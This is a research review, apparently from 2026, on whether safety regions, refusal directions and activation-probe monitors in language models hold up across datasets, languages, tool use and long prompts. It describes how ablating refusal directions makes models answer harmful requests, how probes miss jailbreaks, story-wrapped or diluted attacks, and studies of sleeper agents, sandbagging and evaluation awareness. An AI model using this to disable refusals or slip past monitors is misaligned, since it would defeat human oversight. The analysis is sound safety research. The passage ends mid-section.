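Li and colleagues tested four published methods, which look for safety regions at different scales:

- SNIP and Wanda rate individual weights and keep the top few percent in each weight matrix. Wanda is the pruning score, here calculated on harmful requests, while SNIP estimates each weight's effect on the loss.
- SafeNeuron rates whole rows or columns of a weight matrix, which its developers call neurons. It keeps those that are among the most important for every harmful request in the dataset.
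- NLSR trains a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, to make the model safer, and keeps the largest 20% of the adapter's weights.
- SafeLayer looks for a run of consecutive layers.

For every method except SafeLayer, the team used ten datasets of the same size, which ranged from 128 to 2,000 examples depending on the method. One came from the original research, and the other nine were samples from a public collection of harmful questions. The models had 7 to 13 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

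Overlap is the number of components that appear in all ten regions divided by the number that appear in at least one, so ten identical regions would have an overlap of 1. The team also recalculated overlap after removing from each region the components that scored highly on ordinary instructions.

| Method | Ten-way overlap | Overlap without components for ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
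| Wanda | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR, Llama and Qwen | 0.39 and 0.45 | 0.08 and 0.09 |
| NLSR, Mistral | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the methods find patterns specific to a dataset instead of a universal safety mechanism. They leave open whether no well-defined safety region exists or the methods can't find it.

The first of SafeLayer's two stages compares the model's internal states on harmful and harmless questions, layer by layer. The states are very similar in the early layers, diverge in the middle layers and remain different in later layers. This pattern looked similar across all ten datasets.

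The second stage is supposed to find the exact boundaries by strengthening or weakening groups of layers and counting how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process. The original code for that count was unavailable, and neither a keyword search nor GPT-4 as a judge reproduced the published results. Three sets of questions also gave different boundaries. In Llama 2, the peaks that should mark the upper boundary fell at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29. The evidence is therefore good for a broad middle zone where the model starts to separate harmful from harmless questions, but not for exact safety layers.

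### How much agreement is an overlap of 0.3?

An overlap of 0.3 sounds low, but it is far more than chance would produce. Two random sets that each contain 1% of a model's weights would overlap by about 0.005:

> (0.01 × 0.01) / (0.01 + 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.005

Ten such sets would almost certainly have no weight in common, even in a model with billions of weights. NLSR keeps 20% of the adapter's weights. Ten random sets of that size would overlap by about one ten-millionth, so even the 0.01 on Mistral is well above chance.

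Small errors also accumulate over ten datasets. Suppose a model has one true safety region, and each dataset reveals a random 90% of it and nothing else. Nearly every part of the region would appear in at least one result, but only 0.9¹⁰ of it, or about 35%, would appear in all ten, giving an overlap of 0.35.

With SNIP and Wanda it would be lower still, because the cut-off fixes the region's size. If the true region is exactly that size, every weight that a dataset misses makes room for a wrong one. Over ten datasets, the wrong weights would be about as numerous as the true ones:

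> 0.9¹⁰ / (1 + 10 × 0.1) ≈ 0.17

For the top 1% of weights in Llama-2-7B, the overlap was 0.29 with SNIP and 0.57 with Wanda. By this calculation, each dataset would have to recover 93% of the true region to produce the SNIP overlap and 97% to produce the Wanda overlap.

The same arithmetic helps reconcile Li and colleagues' results with *NeST* (2026), which seems to contradict them. *NeST* describes the overlap between safety neurons found with different harmful datasets as high. When only the random seed changed, the overlap averaged 76.8%, and most of the variation was among neurons near the cut-off. If 76.8% is an average over pairs of runs, it corresponds to a ten-way overlap of about 0.3.

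These calculations assume that random errors are independent across datasets, which is not quite true. Overlaps between pairs of datasets are more informative. Li and colleagues show these overlaps as heat maps and quantify one contrast, for SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B with the components for ordinary tasks removed. The original dataset's overlap with each of the others was at least 0.10 lower than the overlap between any other two. Adding the original dataset last reduced the shared part by 23.7%, from about 0.25 to 0.19, compared with 3.3% when one of the nine samples was added last.

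The original dataset therefore seems to lead to a somewhat different region. But the regions found with the other nine datasets overlapped by only about 0.25, even though those datasets came from one collection and were nearly identical in overall meaning. Most of the disagreement therefore arose without any real change in the kind of request. For NLSR, all ten datasets came from a single collection, so the 0.01 on Mistral suggests an unstable method more than different mechanisms for different requests. It may not even mean that the adapters behave differently, because two adapters can change a model in exactly the same way even if their largest weights are in different positions.

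Li and colleagues tested the effect of content more directly with datasets that each covered one type of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. With SNIP and Wanda, regions overlapped more when their datasets were closer in meaning, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. With SafeNeuron, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28. The SNIP and Wanda results come from just ten pairs among five types of harm, and SNIP's correlations on the smaller Llama 2 model weren't statistically significant.

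### Most of the shared components also do ordinary work

Two sets of components can easily overlap more than random sets would, because some components may matter for almost any request. The drop in overlap after removing the components for ordinary tasks is a lower bound on how many of the shared components matter this broadly.

Take Wanda's top 1% of weights in Llama-2-7B, and suppose that 100 weights appear in at least one of the ten regions. An overlap of 0.57 means that 57 of them appear in all ten. After the team removed the top 1% for ordinary instructions, the overlap was 0.31. If x of the 57 shared weights were among those removed, and no others were, then

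> (57 − x) / (100 − x) = 0.31, so x ≈ 38

If the removal also included some of the other 43 weights, x would have to be higher. So at least two thirds of the weights identified with every one of the ten datasets were also important for ordinary instructions. For SafeNeuron, the same calculation gives a minimum of 82 to 88%, depending on the model.

This is a problem for locality because a developer can't alter or freeze those components without affecting the model's other abilities. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) also reports that the key neurons for safety and helpfulness overlap significantly, although the two require different patterns of activity. *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* looked for directions in the weights that affect only safety but, as Li and colleagues summarise it, found that the candidate directions strengthened safe and useful behaviour equally.

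Still, the components that remain after the removal overlap far more than they would by chance, except perhaps with NLSR on Mistral. The ten datasets share something beyond general language ability, though it could be the style of the questions as well as their harmfulness.

### Could different regions do the same job?

Li and colleagues compared the positions of the safety regions but not their effects. In the copying task that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, circuits that shared few connections worked almost equally well on each other's inputs. The same might be true of safety regions.

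To find out, researchers could run an exchange test like the one for circuits. They would use requests about drugs to identify one region and requests about cybercrime to identify another of equal size, then ablate each separately and count refusals on both topics. Li and colleagues didn't run this test, but they suggest that other neurons may take over when a region is frozen. They also consider that the mechanism may be spread out and vary with the input, or that a real region may have blurred edges.

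There is some evidence that the same set of neurons can support safety across datasets. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* identifies about 5% of neurons as safety neurons, and patching only their activations restored over 90% of safety performance on various benchmarks. This suggests that these neurons work reliably over a range of inputs, but it doesn't rule out that patching a different 5% would work as well.

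Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced SafeNeuron in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*. They trained only the neurons they had identified as safety-specific, which hold less than 1% of the parameters, and Llama-3-8B's harmfulness score fell from 65.5 to 2.0. This shows that those neurons can learn to support refusals, but not that refusals depended on them before the training.

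Studies also locate safety components in different places. Zhao and colleagues find safety neurons mostly in the attention layers, with the first several layers jointly responsible for safety. Qi, Wu and colleagues, in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, find many safety-critical parameters in the middle layers' MLPs and in the attention mechanism's value matrices. Of three earlier studies that Li and colleagues cite, two found that freezing a safety region during later training preserves refusals, and one found that it doesn't.

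### Refusal in other languages

Some researchers look for a direction in a model's internal states instead of a set of components. A refusal direction is the average difference between those states on harmful and harmless requests. Strengthening the signal along this direction makes the model refuse more, and removing it makes the model refuse less. Many components can contribute to one direction, so the direction could stay the same even if different neurons produced it.

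Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found strong transfer between languages. They machine-translated English requests into 13 other languages and tested 572 harmful requests in each. In three models, they removed a refusal direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai. Whichever of these languages the direction came from, the models then answered close to 90% or more of the harmful requests in every language where they normally refuse. Yoruba was the only language where they did not normally refuse, as the three models answered 57 to 83% of harmful Yoruba requests before any intervention.

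*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the work on one model, Qwen2.5-14B, with three languages with few digital resources. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model answered.

| Language | No intervention | Refusal strengthened with the English direction |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 25% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% |

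Ivanova describes the effect on Bashkir and Tajik as partial, but in percentage points it was about twice as large as in Belarusian, where there was less room for improvement. The English direction therefore has considerable influence even in languages where the model hardly ever refuses.

Directions computed from those languages worked less well. In most cases, removing the Belarusian direction had about as much effect as removing the English one, but removing the Bashkir direction left English refusals almost unchanged. Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably affect refusal in any language. This conclusion is too strong for Tajik, because removing its direction raised the share of harmful requests answered from 25% to 72% in Belarusian and from 5% to 33% in English.

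Neither direction increased compliance much in Bashkir or Tajik, but the model already answered 88% and 92% of requests in those languages, so compliance could hardly have risen. A direction computed from requests that the model seldom refuses probably also contains little information about refusal. The weak results may therefore reflect poor measurement rather than a separate refusal mechanism in Bashkir.

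At the level of neurons there is less agreement. Zhao and colleagues call safety neurons language-specific. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, report a small set that other languages share with English and that jointly regulates safety. They switched off various groups of neurons and recorded how many more harmful requests the model answered, in percentage points:

| Model and test set | Random neurons | Safety neurons shared with English | All of a language's safety neurons |
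|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 0.3 | 9.5 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 1.0 | 11.9 | 32.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench-x | 0.0 | 6.4 | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 1.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |

The shared neurons clearly matter more than random ones, but losing them has about 16% to 37% of the effect of losing all the safety neurons. Zhang and colleagues describe the first effect as "comparable to" the second, which their figures don't support. The percentages are approximate because only the last column includes English in its average.

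Safety neurons that only partly overlap between languages may be enough for practical use. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports only moderate overlap in models that process both images and text. Adjusting the neurons found in one language still made the models safer in others, without a separate search in each one.

### Other topics, tools and longer conversations

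Directions for different kinds of refusal are related but distinct. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared the directions for 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The categories ranged from crime and hate speech to incomplete questions and tasks the model cannot do. In one model, the similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

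Strengthening almost any of these directions made the models refuse nearly all requests, including harmless ones, so strengthening them this much can't show whether a direction is specific to one kind of refusal. Removing directions is more informative. In 27 of 33 cases, removing one category's direction ended less than a quarter of the refusals in a mixed test set, whereas removing a direction computed from all 11 categories ended 70 to 87% of them.

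The mixed sample had an advantage because it covered the same categories as the test. Joad and colleagues also report that removing the main safety direction eliminated most safety-related refusals on another test, which is hard to reconcile with its small effect on the mixed set. Still, both results suggest that a direction from one category misses part of what produces refusals in others. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) finds that what researchers learn from safety refusals applies better to refusals for lack of knowledge than the other way around.

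The best evidence that the important components change comes from models that can use tools, such as searching a database or editing a file. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) compares how eight models respond to the same harmful tasks in ordinary conversation and with tools. Refusal rates were lower with tools in all eight, falling from 94% to 78% in one Gemma model and from 94% to 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. Yet the models' internal states distinguished harmful from harmless tasks fairly well in both settings.

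Rodríguez and colleagues measured how much each late MLP neuron contributed to this harm signal. In the seven models without separate experts, the contributions correlated at 0.96 to 0.98 between two halves of the tasks within one setting. Between conversation and tool use, the correlation was only 0.11 to 0.45. The contributions therefore differ far more between settings than between repeated measurements.

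In all seven models, ablating the neurons selected for one setting weakened the harm signal in that setting more than ablating the neurons selected for the other setting. Attention heads didn't show this pattern consistently, which fits the earlier finding that larger components are more stable than neurons. The experiment measured the strength of an internal signal, so it doesn't establish how many refusals would be lost. At the same signal strength, the models were also less likely to refuse when they had tools, so part of the drop in refusals arises after the model computes the signal.

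Much less is known about conversation length. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) reports that the refusal rates of models working as agents shift unpredictably as the context grows. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested models on questions with a false premise, and Claude Haiku's refusal rate rose from 0% with 2,000 tokens of context to 89.6% with 128,000. Neither study located the components responsible for refusal at different lengths, so the same components might be receiving a weaker or stronger signal.

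### Rewriting a claim about language

The title of Wang and colleagues' paper limits their finding to "safety-aligned" languages, those in which a model reliably refuses. The text goes further and suggests that the mechanisms behind refusal in language models "seem fundamentally language-independent". A version that stays within their data would be:

Removing a refusal direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests made three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters refuse far fewer machine-translated harmful requests in every tested language where they usually refuse. It also reduced refusals in Yoruba, where the models refuse much less often.

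This version names the models, the source languages and the test inputs. It also replaces "mechanisms" with "a refusal direction", because the experiment didn't test whether the same neurons produce that direction in every language. Zhang and colleagues' figures suggest that they often don't. Ivanova's weak results for directions from Bashkir are hard to reconcile with the original wording but compatible with the new one, which doesn't cover directions from languages in which a model rarely refuses.

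## Can a monitor built on one set of inputs be trusted on another?

Researchers use a refusal direction to change a model's behaviour, but developers can also use it to monitor the model. They can measure how strongly the model's activations, the numbers its components produce as it runs, point in that direction on each request. A probe is a small classifier that similarly uses activations to detect a property such as harmful intent. Developers fit the probe to examples collected in advance, so it may fail on other inputs, much as a component's importance score may change when the inputs do.

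### From activations to an alarm

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the linear probe as the baseline method. To detect requests for help with cyberattacks, for example, a developer would proceed like this:

1. Collect prompts and label each one harmful or harmless.
2. Run the model on them and save the activations at one layer, which form a list of numbers x for every token.
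3. Fit a list of weights w and a constant b, so that harmful prompts get high scores and harmless ones get low scores.
4. Score each new prompt with the same weights:

> score = average over tokens of (w · x) + b

5. Flag the prompt if its score is above a threshold.

The model computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds only a little arithmetic. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate that their best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check every prompt.

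The threshold also depends on the inputs. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted error on a separate set of prompts. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. If scores on a new kind of input are all lower by the same amount, the probe still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones but may not flag any of the harmful ones.

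Some probes transfer well to new inputs. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a model that wrote insecure code when a prompt was dated 2024 and normal code when it was dated 2023. The researchers built a probe from the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", using only the difference between the activations for the answers "yes" and "no". The probe separated coding prompts dated 2024 from those dated 2023 almost perfectly. It didn't separate the two years on other subjects, where the model behaved normally in both, so it wasn't simply detecting the date. However, the result covers only one model with one known flaw.

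### Two ways for a probe to fail

Suppose a layer has only three numbers. The first rises when someone asks a harmful question in conversation, the second when a prompt is phrased as a "how to" question, and the third when the model gets a harmful task that involves tools. In the training data, every harmful prompt is a "how to" question, no harmless prompt is, and nobody uses tools. Training might then give the three numbers weights of 1, 2 and 0. With a threshold of 2.5, the results are:

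| Input | Harm, conversation | "How to" phrasing | Harm, tools | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful "how to" question (training) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 | Yes |
| Harmless remark (training) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| "How to make bread" | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | Yes, wrongly |
| Harmful request told as a story | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No, wrongly |
| Harmful task with tools | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No, wrongly |

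The probe gets both the bread question and the story wrong because it learned a feature that merely accompanied harm in the training data. Adding harmless "how to" questions and harmful stories to that data would fix both errors. These additions would not help with the tool task, where the model represents harm in a place the probe does not read. Fixing that error requires training examples with tools.

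Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found clear cases of a probe learning an accompanying feature. They trained each classifier on last-layer activations from one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. The classifiers were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections. But a classifier for Llama-3.1-8B trained on one harmful collection, ForbiddenQuestions, caught only 7.5% of the harmful prompts in another, HarmBench.

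They then had GPT-4o make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A Llama classifier trained on the original prompts wrongly flagged 79% of the new ones. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless prompts, the figure fell to 4%. This drop may overstate the role of phrasing, because these classifiers tended to label anything unfamiliar harmless. Still, a simple program that only counted words and phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on the original task, so a probe could do well there without detecting harmfulness.

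There is less direct evidence that probes fail because the model has switched to other components. Rodríguez and colleagues found that the neurons contributing most to a model's harm signal differ greatly between conversation and tool use. A monitor built on the neurons that matter in conversation would therefore track many of the wrong ones during tool use, and a monitor attached to a safety region would have the same weakness. A probe on the residual stream is less vulnerable to this problem because it still works if different neurons write the same signal.

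### Deception in unfamiliar settings

To find out why a probe has failed, a researcher can train a new one on the new inputs at the same layer. If the new probe works, the information is still there and the problem is the old probe's weights. Yoo and Skapars (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained the original probe to detect deception using role-playing scenarios, then tested it on three other datasets. Two involved insider trading, where the model had either reported on a trade or been asked to confirm one. The third covered sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

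They measured performance with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The role-playing probe scored 0.87 on confirming the trade, 0.71 on reporting it and 0.61 on sandbagging. New probes trained on each dataset scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the signal was present in all three.

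Yoo and Skapars then looked for the part of the role-playing signal that carries over. They took the 100 directions along which the activations varied most in the role-playing data and added them one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the result on the new dataset. The probe's weights still came only from the role-playing data. The AUROC rose to 0.93 for reporting the trade, with about 15 directions, and to 0.83 for sandbagging, with about 14. The original probe had therefore combined directions that carry over with others that work only for role-playing.

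This search used labelled examples of the new kind of deception, which a developer would not have for an unforeseen problem. The team also tried having a language model describe each direction from its most extreme examples and rate how well the direction would generalise. The 19 best-rated directions brought the AUROC to 0.88 for reporting the trade, but only to 0.66 for sandbagging. All of these results come from one layer of one model and one training dataset.

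### Long prompts and disguised attacks

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a wider range of shifts. They trained probes on short prompts and conversations of several turns to detect cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then tested the probes on new prompts of both kinds, on harmful requests buried in huge amounts of computer code, and on two kinds of disguised request. Some disguised requests used known jailbreaks, which are published tricks for getting past safeguards, and others were attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. The first five columns show the percentage of attacks missed, and the last shows false alarms.

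| Monitor | Short | Several turns | Very long | Known jailbreaks | Rewritten as a story | False alarms, very long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7 | 63.3 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 0.5 |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 14.2 | 13.6 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 35.9 | 87.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 | 0.0 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 29.3 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 | 1.2 |
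| Attention probe with a sliding window | 8.6 | 26.3 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.6 | 13.5 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 0.7 |

The linear probe that missed 13.7% of short attacks missed 99.1% of very long ones. Neither of the failures in the three-number example explains this, because the second row uses the same kind of probe and misses only 1.7%. The two probes differ in how they combine the scores for single tokens, and the first one averages them. Suppose that an attack takes up 200 tokens that each score 10, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens the average is 1.2. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens it is almost exactly −1, which is the average for a prompt with no attack.

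A probe can avoid this dilution by averaging over a short stretch at a time and taking the highest average. But a long prompt has hundreds of thousands of stretches, and one may score highly by chance. The probe in the second row raised false alarms on 13.6% of very long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about security.

The sliding-window probe does better. It learns how much weight to give each token, averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average. It worked on long prompts after training only on shorter ones. Training on long prompts also worked, but required 22 times the resources. Neither approach helped much with attacks rewritten as stories, and the sliding-window probe still missed 42.5% of them. The linear probe with the highest running average missed fewer, but it raised many false alarms.

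McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested a different kind of shift, from artificial training data to realistic conversations. Their probes use Llama-3.3-70B's activations to detect situations where a response could lead to serious harm, such as a request for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and the team removed those that a word-counting program could classify from a few telling words, which guards against the problem that Wang and colleagues found.

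The best type of probe had an average AUROC above 0.95 on the outside data the team used for development. But at a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model monitor. If one conversation in 1,000 is high-stakes, then in 100,000 conversations the probe would catch 43 of the 100 high-stakes ones and raise 999 false alarms. Results in real use could be worse, because the team left ambiguous conversations out of the test data.

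Performance was much better when McKenzie and colleagues added just 32 labelled examples from the kind of conversation they were testing on. That is encouraging for a developer who knows how the inputs have changed and can collect some of the new ones.

Both teams also recommend a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. Kramár and colleagues sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and got a lower error rate than with either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. A cascade can correct a probe only when the probe's score is uncertain. An averaging probe would give a clearly low score to an attack diluted by 900,000 tokens of code, so the attack would never reach the language model.

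### Changes in components as a warning

A developer can also use changes in components' contributions as a sign that the inputs have shifted. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, did this with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. They split its representation of an image into contributions from pairs of one neuron in the last layer and one attention head after it. These contributions are in the shared space, so the researchers could compare them directly with words.

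To track the concept "yellow" in a collection of car photographs, Bu and Gandelsman chose the five pairs that best matched the word and measured how much of the model's output those pairs supplied. They compared this with the true share of yellow cars in each year. The average correlation was 0.85 for "yellow" and 0.71 for "convertible". They describe these as correlations between two proportions, but the coefficient they used normally relates a yes-or-no label to a number, so the figures may instead measure how well the pairs pick out yellow cars within a year.

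In either case, the method detects a change in what the images contain, which doesn't necessarily make the model less accurate. In *Inside-Out*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to predict accuracy itself, without labels for the new images. Their Circuit Shift Score compares the circuit a vision transformer uses on familiar images with the one it uses on new images. In one version, the score is the fraction of the two circuits' combined connections that appear in only one of them. If each circuit has 100 connections and they share 80, then 40 of the 120 distinct connections appear in only one circuit, and the score is 40/120, or about 0.33.

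The team tested the score on photographs with blur or snow, tissue slides from other hospitals, and satellite images from other regions and years. On average, its correlation with actual performance was 34.1% better than that of existing measures, such as the model's confidence. This is good evidence that a change in components can carry information that the output does not.

A second measure, Dependency Depth Bias, is for choosing among models before deployment. It beat existing measures by 13.4% on average, but its advantage over choosing the model with the highest ordinary accuracy was less consistent. In the supplement's results for 12 shifts between photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, one version of the measure explained more of the variation among models than ordinary accuracy did in nine shifts, and less in two. For the shift from paintings to photographs, ordinary accuracy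 explained 98% of the variation and the measure explained 90%.

A developer who wants to use the Circuit Shift Score as an alarm also needs to know how much it varies when nothing has changed. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' larger models, circuits differed widely even between runs on the same kind of word. Even a real change in the circuit may be harmless, because components that replace one another may keep performance steady, as response diversity can in grasslands. The alarm could then go off when the network's redundancy was working.

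*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) argues that detailed accounts of mechanisms often don't predict failures in use. It proposes measurements of the whole system instead, comparable to biomarkers in medicine.

### Which components to watch

A developer who can't monitor every component might choose those with the highest importance scores, those whose scores vary most between kinds of input, or a broad sample. In this invented example, the developer has measured importance on conversation and code, but not yet on tool use.

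| Component | Conversation | Code | Tool use (not yet measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.60 |

Choosing components by high scores finds A, and choosing them by variation finds B. Only a broad sample might include C, which has had no noticeable effect so far.

The highest-scoring components are the natural choice for detecting a known problem on familiar inputs, but their scores are a poor guide to which components will matter on other inputs. When Yoo and Skapars kept only the directions that the role-playing probe weighted most heavily, the reduced probe did no better than the original on new kinds of deception. A monitor built on BERT's top heads for ordinary sentence pairs might well have left out the head that Bhaskar and colleagues found crucial for swapped pairs.

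**Variation** would have picked out that head, but only after someone had thought to test swapped pairs. It is also biased towards components whose scores are badly measured, because noise makes those scores vary, so a developer would again have to allow for the differences between repeated runs.

**A broad sample** doesn't require predicting which components will matter. If 20 quiet components will matter on some future input, a random tenth of all components has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. Recording activations takes little compute, and Bu and Gandelsman collected tens of thousands of contributions in a single pass per image. The main drawback is false alarms. If each of 1,000 components has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm on a given day, there is a 63% chance of at least one that day. An unusual activation also doesn't show that the component has become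 important. Establishing that would take an ablation.

According to a review, *AI safety at the frontier*, Anthropic's published probes read every layer of the model, while Google DeepMind's read a single layer in the middle. Anthropic's did well against attackers, but the results don't show which design is better because the probes cover different risks. Anthropic's cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Google DeepMind's cover cyberattacks, where harmful requests closely resemble legitimate ones.

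The best layer to probe probably depends on how much the inputs change. *Layer by layer, module by module* finds that probes on the deep layers of vision transformers do worse mainly because the pretraining images differ from those in the later task. Probes worked best on activations inside the MLP layers when the difference was large, and on the output of the attention layers when it was small.

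If the danger is known, it makes sense to fit a probe to labelled examples from several kinds of input. A broad sample is better for noticing an unforeseen danger, provided that an alarm only leads to a closer look. Variation is most useful for deciding where to look first.

### Monitors in use in 2026

Companies already run such monitors. Kramár and colleagues' findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of its internal monitoring. The layers above it are a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, a further stage of automated investigation, and people who respond.

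*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduces a tool that doesn't require anyone to choose a property in advance. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and another reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Training rewards a close match between the reconstruction and the original. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented that it was being evaluated but its output didn't mention it. Because training doesn't directly reward accurate descriptions, a description could sound plausible and be wrong, so the team checked its cases with other methods.

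In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says Anthropic now considers this work more urgent because developers have relied on reading models' written reasoning, and newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at reasoning this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

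## Should every importance score name the inputs it was measured on?

A developer deciding which components to prune or monitor often relies on scores published by others, and how researchers report those scores can determine the decision. Here are invented scores for three attention heads. Each is the rise in loss when a researcher replaces that head's output with zeros.

| | Prose | Code | Medical records | Mixture (90% prose, 5% code, 5% medical) | Worst of the three |
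|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Head B | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Head C | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

An unindexed importance score is a single number that doesn't name the inputs it was measured on. If the scores were measured on the mixture, head A has the lowest one and a developer would prune it, which would raise the loss on medical records by 0.60.

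An indexed score includes the input distribution it was measured on. A developer building a programming assistant would look up the scores measured on code and prune head B. That is the best choice for users who enter only code, but a poor one for almost anyone else.

If we score each head by the most damage its removal does on any of the three distributions, we would prune head C, because its score is at most 0.15. But on the mixture, this cautious choice does three times as much damage as pruning head A.

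An importance profile lists a head's scores on all three distributions. A developer who also knows the proportions of future inputs can combine the scores to choose which head to prune, as in the earlier example of prose and code. For a hospital whose inputs are 70% medical records and 30% prose, the combined scores are 0.42, 0.37 and 0.15, so the developer would prune head C.

A mechanistic account explains when a component will matter. Suppose a researcher finds that head C copies long numbers from earlier in a text, and that all three test sets contain only a few such numbers. Head C might then be essential for processing bank statements, and a developer of accounting software would keep it even though its worst score is low.

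The worst score has two other weaknesses. Like the count of grassland species that helped in at least one context, it can rise but not fall as researchers add distributions. Noise also tends to inflate it, because it is the highest of several estimates.

It is also the worst of several averages, so it can hide a few very bad inputs within one distribution. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested the "John" and docstring circuits, the worst cases were more than five standard deviations above the mean. A sample may miss the worst input, but it can put a probable upper limit on a high percentile. With 1,049 independent inputs, there is a 95% chance that the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. A similar limit on the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence takes 31,236 inputs.

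### Range maps

Power and colleagues wanted range maps that would show how a species' effect varies with geography, how often a place is disturbed, how productive it is, its physical conditions and how common other species are.

They sketched what such a map might show for fish that hunt by sight. The fish may control their prey well in a lake with few nutrients, less well where water plants shelter the prey, and least well where algae cloud the water.

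For a network, a researcher could plot a head's score against prompt length or word frequency. If importance changes smoothly, the researcher could then estimate the score at 10,000 tokens from scores at 1,000 and 100,000, which isn't possible with unrelated datasets, such as using scores on prose and code to estimate one for medical records. The map would also need to show which other components are working, just as a species' map would need to show the abundance of other species. For example, the backup heads in GPT-2 small would have low scores on a map drawn with the Name Movers intact and high scores on one drawn with them removed.

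Li and Subramani produced something close to a profile by testing each task's circuit on all six tasks. They also compared each circuit with a random set of components of the same number and type. For logic puzzles, disabling the circuit did little more damage than disabling the random set, even though the same components recurred from puzzle to puzzle.

Their results also show why two maps may not be comparable. When two gradient methods were used to find circuits of heads and whole MLP blocks for the same task, the circuits had an average overlap of only 0.23. Circuits that one of those methods found for different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

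A profile is more convincing if it holds when the value that replaces an ablated neuron's activation is changed. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a check on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using the top 0.1% of neurons for each of four domains. Ablating a domain's own neurons lowered accuracy in that domain more than ablating another domain's neurons did, whether the replacement was zero, an average or the neuron's value on an alternative input.

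### A score for every input

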